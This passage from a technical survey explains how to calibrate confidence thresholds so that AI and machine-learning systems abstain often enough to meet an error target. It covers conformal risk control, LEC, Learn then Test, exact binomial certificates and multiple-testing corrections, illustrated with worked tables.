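*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) offers a more useful substitute for monotonicity, based on how much the choice of threshold depends on any single case.

Each of the $n+1$ cases, including the next one, has two losses, one at a threshold chosen from the other $n$ cases and one at a threshold chosen from all $n+1$. The rule for choosing the threshold is $\beta$-stable if the first kind of loss exceeds the second by at most $\beta$ on average. Under exchangeability, the next case is equivalent to any other omitted case, so its expected loss equals the expected average of the first kind of loss. If the threshold chosen from all $n+1$ cases meets the target, the expected loss on the next case is therefore at most the target plus $\beta$.

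For a loss that never rises with the threshold, conformal risk control has $\beta = 0$, which gives back the earlier theorem. For the error per answer, Angelopoulos studies the rule that picks the lowest threshold at which the calibration cases' total linear loss is at most zero. Let $K$ be the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold moves when one case drops out. Then

$$\beta \le \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}.$$

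In the table, the total rises from −5 to +60 over the 300 cases below threshold 0.70. If the errors are evenly spread, that is about 0.22 per case, so the total reaches zero about 23 cases below 0.70. Removing one error lowers the total by 0.95, which moves the threshold past four or five more cases, and the bound on $\beta$ is about 0.4 percentage points. If the model instead erred on close to 5% of the cases near the threshold, the total would hardly change from one case to the next, and removing one error could move the threshold past hundreds of cases. A score that separates good answers from bad ones therefore improves the guarantee as well as the acceptance rate.

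The bound depends on the unknown population, so an operator has to estimate $\beta$. Angelopoulos uses the bootstrap. He draws samples of $n+1$ cases with replacement from the calibration set, runs the leave-one-out comparison on each, and averages the differences. He then lowers the target by this average.

He tried this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images, a standard network, its largest softmax output as the score and a target of 90% accuracy among the answers. The estimated slack was 0.006. Over 100 resamplings of the data, accuracy was just under 90% with the uncorrected rule and just over 90% with the corrected one. A third method, Learn then Test, which tests thresholds to obtain a certificate for the calibration set in hand, was much more cautious, and its results varied more. The comparison fairly shows how cautious each method is, but their guarantees differ. Learn then Test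 allowed a 10% chance of missing the target, whereas the other two aim only to meet it on average and can miss it about half the time.

The corrected rule also lacks a complete proof, because the theorem holds for the true $\beta$ and Angelopoulos leaves guarantees for the bootstrap estimate to future work. This gap matters little for losses that change smoothly. In a test on marking polyps in medical images, where the loss was the share of marked pixels outside the polyp, the estimate of $\beta$ was 0.00007.

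### Dividing by the acceptance rate

A slack of $\beta$ in the linear loss is not a slack of $\beta$ in the error per answer. Let $\bar a$ be the acceptance rate averaged over calibration sets, $\bar a = E[A_{n+1}(\hat t)]$. Then

$$\frac{E[L_{n+1}A_{n+1}(\hat t)]}{E[A_{n+1}(\hat t)]} = \alpha + \frac{E[g_{n+1}(\hat t)]}{\bar a} \le \alpha + \frac{\beta}{\bar a}.$$

With $\beta = 0.006$ and an acceptance rate of 85%, the excess over the target error rate is at most 0.7 percentage points. At an acceptance rate of 10%, it can be up to 6 points, so a 10% target could become a 16% error rate. The linear loss is averaged over all cases, including those the system doesn't answer, so a few excess errors have little effect on it when the system seldom answers.

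Angelopoulos's Corollary 3 omits the division and puts the probability that a released answer is right at no less than $1 - \alpha - \beta$. His derivation treats a bound on the linear loss as equivalent to a bound on the error per answer, which is correct only when the linear loss is at most zero. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, point out that the corollary does not follow from the bound on the loss. It may still be true, because the formula for $\beta$ can overestimate the gap. In one of their simulations, it gave nearly five times the actual gap. The omission hardly matters for the ImageNet test unless the network declined most of the images, since the excess stays within one percentage point at any acceptance rate above 60%.

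An operator can avoid the division by keeping a reserve. Instead of a total linear loss of at most zero, the rule can demand a total of at most $-n\beta$. If the reserve covers the slack, the expected linear loss is at most zero, and the error per answer is at most $\alpha$ at any acceptance rate. In the table, a slack of 0.4 percentage points calls for a total of −8 or lower. Threshold 0.70, at −5, no longer qualifies, and the operator has to move up to 0.80 and give up 300 answers. (Strictly, $\beta$ has to be the slack of this stricter rule.)

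### A counterexample and its repair

*LEC* (2025), short for Linear Expectation Constraints, uses a small fixed reserve: it picks the lowest threshold at which the calibration total is at most −1. Threshold 0.70 meets this condition. In its experiments on text and image questions, the observed error per answer stayed below the target. The paper presents the method as less conservative than methods that add a worst-case safety margin.

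Wang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on LEC, later published a population on which the rule breaks its guarantee. Ranked from the highest score to the lowest, the cases look like this:

| Cases | Model's answers | Error per answer if the system answers everything down to here |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | all right | 0% |
| Next 10% | all wrong | 50% |
| Next 40% | all right | 16.7% |
| Bottom 40% | all wrong | 50% |

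The target is 20%, and the 25 calibration cases are drawn independently. The choice depends only on how many cases fall in each band, so Wang and colleagues could calculate the result exactly by summing over all 3,276 possible combinations of counts. The error per answer is 20.8%. The system answers 26% of cases on average, and it declines every case for 54% of calibration sets.

Those abstentions help explain the failure. When some threshold passes, the calibration total is −1 or lower, and the amount below zero is the reserve. When none passes, the system abstains and the total is zero, leaving no reserve. Over samples of 26 cases, the average reserve is 0.0227 per case, too small to cover the average gap of 0.0248. The original proof omitted this gap because it treated the next case as interchangeable with the calibration cases even after those cases had determined the threshold.

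An excess of 0.8 percentage points on an invented population with 25 calibration cases is tolerable in practice. The rule also came close to its target on real questions. Wang and colleagues ran it with four language models on three question sets at five targets each, and the pooled error per answer exceeded the target in 21 of the 60 combinations. An interval for the variation between data splits lay wholly above the target in only four of them, all on trivia questions. With the target at 20%, the worst result was 20.2%. An operator who wants roughly the right error rate could accept that, but could not treat it as a guarantee.

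The repair, SC-LEC, starts from a threshold that is already safe. The operator uses separate labelled data to find such an anchor and to establish, with a failure probability $\delta$, that its expected linear loss is at most $-\eta$. The final calibration set may then lower the threshold, but only far enough to admit $h$ more calibration cases. By the symmetry of ranks, the next case falls in that extra stretch with probability at most $h/(n+1)$, and there it costs at most $1-\alpha$. The simpler of the two versions therefore has an expected linear loss of at most

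$$-\eta(1-q) + \frac{(1-\alpha)h}{n+1},$$

where $q$ bounds the chance that the anchor itself fails the test on the final calibration set. The operator takes the largest $h$ that keeps this at or below zero.

Suppose the anchor is threshold 0.90 in the table, and its true linear loss equals the observed loss, $-30/2{,}000 = -0.015$. Then $q$ is about 0.003 and $h$ is 31. The system may increase its answers from 1,000 to 1,031, although the observed errors at threshold 0.80 would have allowed 1,400. The margin runs out quickly because the formula allows for every extra answer being wrong.

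The experimental results are similarly conservative. The table covers one model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, at a 20% target, averaged over 100 repetitions. Each cell gives the acceptance rate followed by the error per answer.

| Questions | LEC | Anchor alone | SC-LEC, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 99.96% / 16.0% | 67.3% / 5.4% | 77.5% / 7.8% |
| School science | 99.9% / 4.7% | 93.3% / 2.6% | 99.9% / 4.7% |
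| Trivia | 63.8% / 20.2% | 37.2% / 9.9% | 39.0% / 10.4% |

On the common-sense questions, the system's error rate was 7.8%, well below the 20% allowed. Much of this gap comes from the main experiment's choice of the anchor with the widest margin. Choosing the anchor with the most answers among those that passed raised the acceptance rate to almost 100% and the error per answer to 16.0%. The second version of SC-LEC, built on the stability argument, could not certify any design on the trivia questions at this target, so it declined every question.

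SC-LEC needs more labels than LEC. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data used for the anchor, its error per answer is at most $\alpha$ on average over the final calibration set and the next case. Learn then Test answered more questions than the simpler version in 51 of the 60 combinations and fewer in only six, even though one would expect its full certificate for the chosen threshold to reduce the number of answers. On this evidence, an operator who wants a proven bound on the error per answer gains little by accepting one that holds only on average.

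### A short list of thresholds

A different approach accepts the unmodified rule and bounds how far luck can carry it. Aldirawi and colleagues assume independent draws, a loss between 0 and $B$, and $m$ candidate thresholds fixed in advance, the last of which meets the target on average. The expected loss at the selected threshold is then at most $\alpha + D$, with

$$D = B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2m)}}.$$

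The main term has order $\sqrt{\log m/n}$. It comes from bounding the largest gap between observed and true average loss over all $m$ thresholds at once. Adding thresholds increases $D$ only slightly, because the term depends on the logarithm of $m$. With 10,000 calibration cases, $D$ is 1.8 percentage points for 100 thresholds and 1.9 for 200. $D$ shrinks slowly with more data. With 100 thresholds, it falls from 5.6 points at 1,000 cases to 0.6 at 100,000. Aldirawi and colleagues also construct distributions on which the rule exceeds its target by an amount of this order, so no sharper proof could remove the term for this rule in general, though a different rule might do better.

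For the table, the bound is too loose to help. The linear loss plus $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and there are six candidates, counting the option of declining everything, so $D$ = 3.0 percentage points. If the system answers 85% of cases on average, dividing by the acceptance rate raises this to 3.5 points. The guarantee is then 8.5%, which is higher than the model's 8% error rate when it answers everything.

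Lowering the target by $D$ in advance restores the original target, but only if the last candidate meets the lowered target. For the error per answer, the natural fallback is to decline everything, but its linear loss is zero, which is too high. The operator would need a threshold already known to meet the target by a clear margin, like the anchor in SC-LEC. The formula for $D$ also doesn't account for how rare errors are. A version that uses the observed variance of the losses gives a smaller $D$ when the losses vary little.

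### Calibrating on accepted cases only

The error per answer is hard to control because one threshold determines both which cases the system answers and how many of those answers are wrong. A system that can output several candidate labels has a second setting, the size of its prediction sets, so it can control acceptance and error separately. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* first sets the threshold to reach a chosen acceptance rate, using the scores but not the labels. It then runs conformal risk control on the prediction sets, using only the accepted calibration cases. Adding labels to a set never increases the chance of missing the true one, so this loss is monotone in set size, as the proof requires.

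At threshold 0.80 in the table, the system accepts 1,400 cases and its single answers are wrong for 49 of them, or 3.5%. Suppose the operator wants at most 2% of the accepted cases' sets to miss the true label. The rule allows 27 misses, since (27 + 1)/(1,400 + 1) is just under 2%. The sets must therefore grow until they contain the true label in 22 of the 49 cases where the single answer was wrong.

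However, selection can break exchangeability if the threshold depends on the calibration scores but not on the next case's score. The exact version of the method therefore computes the threshold from all $n+1$ scores, including that of the next case. This treats every case alike, so the accepted cases remain exchangeable, but it requires a new calculation for every new case. A second version computes both settings once from the calibration set and adds safety margins, which gives a certificate instead of an average guarantee.

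The two versions performed almost identically on small photographs in ten classes and on retinal scans graded for diabetic eye disease. With a 10% target, the second version had an average loss of about 9.6% on the photographs and 9.3% on the scans. Its sets for accepted cases averaged about 2.5 labels for the photographs and 2.6 of the five possible grades for the scans, which leaves a lot of doubt about the accepted scans. Declined cases would have needed even larger sets. The algorithm can also search for the acceptance threshold that gives the smallest sets, but the theorem for the exact version does not cover the result of that search.

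None of this helps a system that has to give a single answer. It can't enlarge a prediction set to reduce its error, so when its acceptance rate is fixed, the error rate among the answers it gives depends on the model.

### What the average hides

For prediction sets, the spread behind the average has an exact form. Suppose the draws are independent and the scores have no ties. Replace each calibration score with its percentile in the population, and the scores become $n$ random points between 0 and 1. Conformal prediction places its cut-off at one of these points, and the position of that point is the true coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates give the resulting distribution, which Vladimir Vovk derived:

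$$\text{coverage given the calibration set} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l,\ l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor.$$

At a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and about 1 point with 1,000. Mean coverage is just over 90% at both sizes, but a little under half of calibration sets give coverage below 90%. With 100 cases, about one set in twenty gives coverage below 85%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 cases enough for most purposes, since coverage then usually falls between 88% and 92%. Halving the width of that range would take about 4,000 cases.

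The same reasoning applies to the error per case. If the operator of the system in the table lets the threshold vary continuously and allows 99 calibration errors, the true error per case follows a Beta(100, 1,901) distribution, with a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The true rate is above the 5% target for nearly half of all calibration sets, though it rarely exceeds 6%. A method that uses almost all of its allowed error on average has to exceed the target about as often as it stays below it.

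Experiments with other losses gave similar results. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a model that marks polyps, then measured the share of polyp pixels it missed on 781 others. With a 10% target, the mean over 1,000 random splits was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.1 points, part of which reflects the limited number of test images. When Aldirawi and colleagues applied the uncorrected rule to object detection, the test loss exceeded its target in 48% of 3,000 splits, even though its average was close to the target. Lowering the target by $D$ cut this to about 1% but increased the average number of detected objects per set from 5.1 to 8.7.

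An average guarantee on the error per answer hides something more. It bounds the expected number of errors divided by the expected number of answers, so calibration sets that lead to many answers carry more weight, and those that lead to total abstention carry none. Suppose two calibration sets are equally likely. The first leads to a system that answers 90% of cases with 4% errors, and the second to a system that answers 10% with 14% errors. The guaranteed quantity is

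$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.14}{0.9 + 0.1} = 5\%,$$

although the plain average of the two error rates is 9%. A 5% guarantee holds, and an operator who happened to draw the second calibration set would be running a system that gets one answer in seven wrong.

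## High-probability certificates for a fixed threshold

A certificate bounds the error for the one calibration set the operator has, with a small chance of failure. If $\hat t$ is the threshold the procedure selects, the requirement is

$$P\big(R(\hat t) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over the draw of the calibration set. $R(\hat t)$, the true error per answer, already averages over future cases. If a procedure finds no acceptable threshold, it declines every case, and its error counts as zero.

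Machine-learning papers often call this a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces the idea to the "tolerance regions" that Wilks and other statisticians developed in the 1940s. In this section, the operator fixes one threshold before looking at the calibration cases, then uses those cases only to decide whether to use that threshold. Trying several thresholds on the same data requires a correction, which the next section describes.

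### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the system answers $m$ of the calibration cases at the fixed threshold and gets $e$ of them wrong. If the cases are independent draws, each answer is wrong with probability $R(t)$, independently of the others, so the number of errors has a binomial distribution. The probability of seeing $e$ errors or fewer when the true rate is $p$ is

$$B(e; m, p) = \sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{m}{j} p^j (1-p)^{m-j}.$$

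This probability falls as $p$ rises. The upper bound $U$ is the largest $p$ for which the probability is at least $\delta$. If the true rate is above $U$, the observed count lies in a lower tail of the true distribution with total probability at most $\delta$. So $U$ is below the true rate with probability at most $\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. Clopper and Pearson published this construction in 1934.

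The number of answers $m$ is random, since another calibration set would contain more or fewer cases above the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv handle this by conditioning on $m$. For every possible value of $m$, the bound fails with probability at most $\delta$, so it fails with probability at most $\delta$ when we average over $m$. The operator therefore doesn't need to know the acceptance rate. Tan points out that a guarantee about the acceptance rate itself would need a separate bound.

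The table gives the exact bound and Hoeffding's simpler bound at $\delta = 5\%$ for the 2,000 calibration cases. The bounds in each row assume that the operator fixed only that row's threshold in advance.

| Threshold | Errors / answers | Observed rate | Exact bound | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 / 600 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.90 | 20 / 1,000 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 0.80 | 49 / 1,400 | 3.5% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
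| 0.70 | 80 / 1,700 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| 0 | 160 / 2,000 | 8.0% | 9.1% | 10.7% |

With a 5% target, threshold 0.80 passes and 0.70 fails, although the average rules of the previous section would select 0.70. If the true error rate at 0.80 were 5%, a sample of 1,400 answers would contain 49 or fewer errors only 0.4% of the time. The corresponding probability at 0.70 is 31%. To pass at 0.70, the system could make only about 70 errors in 1,700 answers. An operator who uses 0.80 to get a certificate therefore receives 300 fewer answers than at 0.70.

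Threshold 0.70 would pass if the target applied to the error per case. The system made 80 errors in 2,000 cases, which gives an exact bound of 4.8%.

Hoeffding's bound adds a fixed margin to the observed rate:

$$\frac{e}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The margin is 3.3 percentage points for 1,400 answers, however few errors they contain, because the formula allows for losses that vary as much as those of a system that errs half the time. With this margin, no threshold in the table would pass. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) also derives a sharper formula based on relative entropy, which gives 4.8% at threshold 0.80. But there is little reason to approximate when losses are right-or-wrong, and *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) recommends always using the exact bound in that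 case. For losses that can take values between 0 and 1, the binomial formula does not apply, and the paper recommends a bound that adapts to the observed variance.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the binomial bound to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with about 5,000 calibration images and a failure probability of 0.1%. For a 1% target error, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The test error was below the target at all six levels they tried. However, the bounds they report are lower than their formula gives. At the 1% target, the calibration figures correspond to about 31 errors in 3,900 answers. The exact bound at $\delta = 0.1\%$ is then about 1.3%, even without a correction for searching over thresholds, but they report 0.99%. The test results are good evidence that the score ranks these images well, but one random split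 cannot confirm a failure probability of 0.1%.

### The smallest sample that can pass

Even a perfect record is not enough if it is short. With no errors in $m$ answers, the binomial probability reduces to $(1-\alpha)^m$, so the system can pass only if $(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta$, or

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Target | Exact bound, $\delta = 5\%$ | Exact bound, $\delta = 10\%$ | Hoeffding's bound, $\delta = 5\%$ |
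|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 22 | 150 |
| 5% | 59 | 45 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 230 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,302 | about 1.5 million |

For small targets and $\delta = 5\%$, the exact requirement is close to $3/\alpha$. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits the underlying calculation to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and applies it to safety tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful output on 520 independent test prompts, its harm rate on prompts of that kind is below about 0.57%, at 95% confidence. Establishing a bound ten times lower would take ten times as many prompts, again with no harmful output.

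These numbers count only answered cases, so a system that answers 10% of its cases needs about 590 labelled cases to collect 59 answers. By comparison, conformal risk control can accept a 5% target for the error per case after 19 cases without an error.

Approximations are risky in this range. Langford criticises the common practice of using the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, because the interval has zero width when no errors are observed. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) uses a better approximation, under which a diagnostic system can meet a 95% accuracy requirement with 52 error-free cases instead of 59. A system with a true error rate of exactly 5% has a 6.9% chance of making no errors in 52 cases, so the real failure probability is somewhat higher than the nominal 5%. The paper also tests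 a lenient criterion that needs only 19 error-free cases, which the same system would meet 38% of the time.

The minimum is also a poor guide to how much data to collect, because it assumes no errors. For a 5% target at $\delta = 5\%$, the minimum is 59 answers, but it rises to 93 if one is wrong and 124 if two are. A system with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting all 59 answers right. If the true rate is 3.5%, as observed at threshold 0.80, the chance of certifying the 5% target is about 35% with 400 answers and 86% with 1,400.

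*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) estimated such requirements for a program that suppresses false alarms in intensive care. The requirement was the smallest calibration sample at which some setting passed in every repetition, after correcting for trying 59 or 885 settings. A 5% target required 500 to 800 alarm events in one evaluation and 2,000 to 4,000 in the other. At 1%, even 8,000 events were too few, and in one configuration no amount of data would have helped, because the model's true risk exceeded the target at the smallest useful volume.

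### How often an issued certificate is false

The failure probability $\delta$ limits how often a bad system, one whose true error exceeds the target, passes the test. It is easily mistaken for the chance that a given certificate is false. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate systems with $\delta = 0.05$, each at one fixed threshold and with its own calibration set. The true error per answer is just above the 5% target for 990 of them and far below it for the other ten. Each bad system passes with a probability of nearly 5%, so about 50 of them pass. Even if all ten good systems pass, about five in six certificates are false, although every test met its guarantee.

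To find the chance that a certificate is true, the company also needs to know how common good systems were to begin with. Passing multiplies the odds that a system is good by

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})},$$

which here is about 20 at most. That improves the odds from 10 : 990 to about 1 : 5. If 900 of the systems had been good and 90% of those had passed, there would be 810 true certificates and about five false ones.

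The evidence is weaker if good systems often fail or if good and bad systems are hard to tell apart. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

A similar problem can arise with a single system when the procedure rarely issues a certificate. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) shows that if a procedure issues a certificate with probability $P$, the chance that an issued certificate is false is at most $\delta/P$. When $P$ is no larger than $\delta$, this bound allows every issued certificate to be false. Even a procedure that ignores the data, answers everything with probability $\delta$ and otherwise abstains would satisfy the definition of a certificate for any model.

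Balaji simulated the problem for programs that check a language model's reasoning, with 20,000 calibration sets per setting and $\delta = 10\%$. The procedure searched over several thresholds and corrected for the search. In a favourable setting, it issued certificates for 56% of calibration sets, and 0.3% of those certificates were false. With a weaker score, 78 calibration problems and a target of half the model's error rate, it issued certificates for only 0.4% of the sets, and 69% of those certificates were false. The overall failure rate was at most 0.3% in every setting, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem.

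Published results can also hide how often an issued certificate is false. *Evidence sufficiency assessment* reports a "false-certification rate" over 200 random splits of its data, but it counts false certificates as a share of all splits, including those where the system deferred every case. An operator would want the rate among issued certificates, which is the reported rate divided by the share of splits that received a certificate.

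The false certificates in Balaji's simulations mostly went to systems whose true error was only slightly above the target. In seven of the eight settings, the typical true error exceeded the target by 4% to 12% of its value, which would be 5.2% to 5.6% for a 5% target. Larger calibration sets make serious failures very unlikely. A system with a true error rate of 6% would pass a 5% test about 0.05% of the time with 1,400 calibration answers, compared with 2.6% of the time with 59.

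Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, object that conformal methods control a loss averaged over many unobserved datasets. They instead derive a distribution for the expected loss given the observed losses. For $e$ errors in $m$ answers, this distribution is Beta$(e+1,\ m-e)$. Its 95th percentile is the exact binomial bound, and its mean is $(e+1)/(m+1)$, the quantity that conformal risk control compares with the target. For threshold 0.70, the mean is 4.8% and the 95th percentile is 5.6%, so the threshold passes the average rule but not the certificate.

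Snell and Griffiths present their bound as valid for every prior belief about the system, but the derivation assumes that seeing the losses gives no information about their percentiles in the population. A company that knows 990 of its 1,000 candidate systems are bad has such information, and for that company a 95% probability that a certified system is good would be far too high.

### Converting one guarantee into the other

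An average guarantee implies a weak certificate. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most $\alpha$ reaches a level $c$ with probability at most $\alpha/c$. If the error per case is 5% on average, it is 10% or more for at most half of calibration sets, and 50% or more for at most a tenth. At a failure probability of 5%, the inequality only bounds the error by 100%, which is useless. To certify an error of at most 5% with that failure probability, an operator would have to set the average target at $\alpha\delta = 0.25\%$. With 2,000 cases, conformal risk control then allows four calibration errors, whereas the exact binomial test allows 83.

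The conversion is even weaker for the error per answer, because the average guarantee weights each calibration set by the number of answers it leads to. Markov's inequality therefore limits only the share of all answers that come from badly calibrated systems. The share of calibration sets that produce such systems may be larger if those sets lead to few answers.

Markov's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of errors, but the actual spread is often known. Hulsman uses the Beta distribution of coverage to convert exactly between the two guarantees for prediction sets. With 2,000 calibration cases, the Beta distribution in the previous section implies that the rule keeping the average error per case at 5% also keeps the true rate below 5.8% for 95% of calibration sets. An earlier bound by Vovk, which *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022)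 builds on, uses Hoeffding's inequality and gives a limit of 7.7%.

In the other direction, a certificate limits the plain average of the true error over calibration sets. In the worst case, the error is exactly $\alpha$ when the certificate holds and 100% when it fails, which gives

$$(1-\delta)\,\alpha + \delta = \alpha + \delta - \alpha\delta.$$

With the error target and the failure probability both at 5%, the average error could be as high as 9.75%, but this bound is far too pessimistic for the error per case. A rule that lowers the threshold until it has admitted 83 calibration errors has an average error per case of at most 84/2,001, or 4.2%. A certificate usually brings the average below the target because the procedure has to leave a margin for unlucky calibration sets.

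The choice of guarantee affects how to judge a test result. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, calibrated a language model to submit wrong answers on at most 6.5% of mathematics problems on average. On one set of 500 test problems, the rate was 7.1%. This is compatible with the average guarantee, and it would not refute a high-probability certificate either, because the sampling error is about one percentage point. The model submitted answers to 41% of the problems, so about 17% of its submitted answers were wrong, and no certificate of 5% errors per submitted answer would have been possible at that threshold.

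### The next case and the next batch

A certificate limits the average error rate over all the cases the model answers, and cases just above the threshold are riskier than that average. The threshold 0.80 is certified for a 5% error limit, but the model was wrong on 7.3% of the 400 cases with scores between 0.80 and 0.90.

The number of errors in a batch also varies by chance, even when the certificate is true. If the true error rate is 3.5%, about one in seven batches of 100 answers will contain more than five errors. If the rate is 5%, the highest the certificate allows, about 2.8% of such batches will contain ten or more. The certificate is false with probability at most 5%. Adding these two probabilities shows that, with probability at least 92%, either the system has no certificate and declines every case, or the next 100 answers contain at most nine errors.

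Chance variation between batches averages out over many batches, but the effect of an unlucky calibration set persists. If the true error at the certified threshold is 5.5%, it stays at 5.5% for every later batch until the operator recalibrates.

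## Choosing a threshold and keeping the certificate valid

An operator usually has several candidate thresholds and wants the loosest one that passes a test with the exact binomial bound, since it gives the most answers. Testing them all and choosing this one can certify a bad threshold with probability greater than $\delta$, even though each test alone has at most a $\delta$ chance of doing so. The probability can grow because every bad threshold tested is another chance for a lucky pass.

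### How a search adds failures

Suppose the score carries no information and the model gets slightly more than 5% of its answers wrong at every threshold. With a 5% error target, the only correct decision is to decline every case. The operator sets $\delta$ at 5% and tries four thresholds, which accept 59, 93, 124 and 153 of the calibration cases.

| Cases accepted | Errors allowed | Chance that this threshold passes | Chance that this or a stricter one passes |
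|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 10.6% |

A false certificate is about twice as likely as $\delta$ allows. Its probability is still well below the sum of the four thresholds' individual chances, which is about 20%, because the accepted sets overlap. The 153 cases include the 59, so a lucky run among the highest scores makes all four thresholds more likely to pass.

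On real data the excess can be small. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) studied models that choose among options supplied by the caller. He treated 2,000 labelled requests as the whole population, drew 10,000 calibration samples of 1,000 from them, and counted how often each rule picked a threshold that missed its accuracy target. Taking the loosest threshold whose observed accuracy met the target failed in 39% to 53% of samples wherever the target was hard to meet. Taking the loosest threshold that passed a test almost identical to the exact binomial test failed in at most 3.7%, within the 5% allowance. Most of the first rule's failures therefore came from using no safety margin. But the second rule has no general guarantee, and the example with four thresholds shows that it can exceed the allowance.

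The simplest remedy is to split the data, choosing the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The test needs no correction because it checks only one threshold. But it also uses fewer answers, which makes it less likely to certify a threshold that meets the target. If the true error at threshold 0.80 is 3.5%, a test on about 700 answers certifies the 5% target roughly 60% of the time, compared with 86% for 1,400 answers.

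### Dividing the failure probability

An operator who wants to use all the data for testing can fix $N$ thresholds in advance and test each at level $\delta/N$. By the union bound, the chance that at least one bad threshold passes is at most the sum of the bad thresholds' individual chances of passing, which is at most $\delta$. This procedure is called the Bonferroni correction.

For the five thresholds in the table of 2,000 cases, each test has a failure probability of 1%. Threshold 0.80 still passes, because a true error rate of 5% would produce so few errors only 0.43% of the time. It would pass with up to eleven thresholds but fail with twelve, because the limit for each test would then fall to 0.42%.

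The correction is valid no matter how the tests depend on one another, but it is much stricter than necessary when they overlap. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) therefore replaces it with a simulation of how the estimates at neighbouring thresholds fluctuate together. The resulting bounds are often much tighter, but they rely on a large-sample approximation.

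### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of threshold as a general multiple-testing problem. The method has three steps.

First, the operator lists the candidate thresholds $t_1, \dots, t_N$ without looking at the calibration data. Each has a null hypothesis that it is unacceptable:

$$H_j: R(t_j) > \alpha.$$

Rejecting $H_j$ certifies the threshold.

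Second, the operator computes a p-value for each hypothesis. For right-or-wrong losses, with $e_j$ errors in $m_j$ answers, it is the binomial probability

$$p_j = P\big(\text{Bin}(m_j, \alpha) \le e_j\big).$$

If the threshold is bad, then $p_j \le u$ with probability at most $u$, for every $u$ between 0 and 1. The exact upper bound is at or below the target if and only if $p_j \le \delta$.

Third, a multiple-testing procedure takes the p-values and returns a set of certified thresholds. The procedure must control the family-wise error rate, the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis. If this rate is at most $\delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every threshold in the set meets the target. The operator can therefore choose any threshold in the set by any criterion, and can reuse the calibration data to do so.

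The Bonferroni correction is one such procedure. Another is fixed-sequence testing, which does not divide $\delta$. The operator fixes an order, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest, tests each hypothesis at the full level $\delta$, and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. In the example with four thresholds, the first bad threshold is the one that accepts 59 cases, so the chance of a false certificate is 4.8% instead of 10.6%.

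On the table of 2,000 cases, with a 5% target and $\delta$ = 5%, the procedure runs as follows.

| Threshold | Errors / answers | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 / 600 | 0.00000007 | pass |
| 0.90 | 20 / 1,000 | 0.0000008 | pass |
| 0.80 | 49 / 1,400 | 0.0043 | pass |
| 0.70 | 80 / 1,700 | 0.31 | fail, stop |
| 0 | 160 / 2,000 | not needed | not tested |

The operator uses threshold 0.80 and answers 70% of cases. A finer grid would allow more answers without increasing $\delta$. If the errors between 0.80 and 0.70 are evenly spread, a threshold with 1,500 answers would have about 59 errors and a p-value of 3%, so the walk could reach at least that threshold.

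The proof does not require the error per answer to fall as the threshold rises. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) presents the method as if it did, but its estimate of the method's advantage over the Bonferroni correction is still useful. With 100 thresholds and $\delta$ = 10%, the safety margin in Hoeffding's bound is 1.73 times smaller. This advantage can determine whether any policy is certified. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), testing in two orders learned from separate data certified an answering policy in 23 and 22 of 300 calibration runs at the main target, while the Bonferroni correction certified none. With a target of 0.5%, no policy was certified in any order.

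### Where to start

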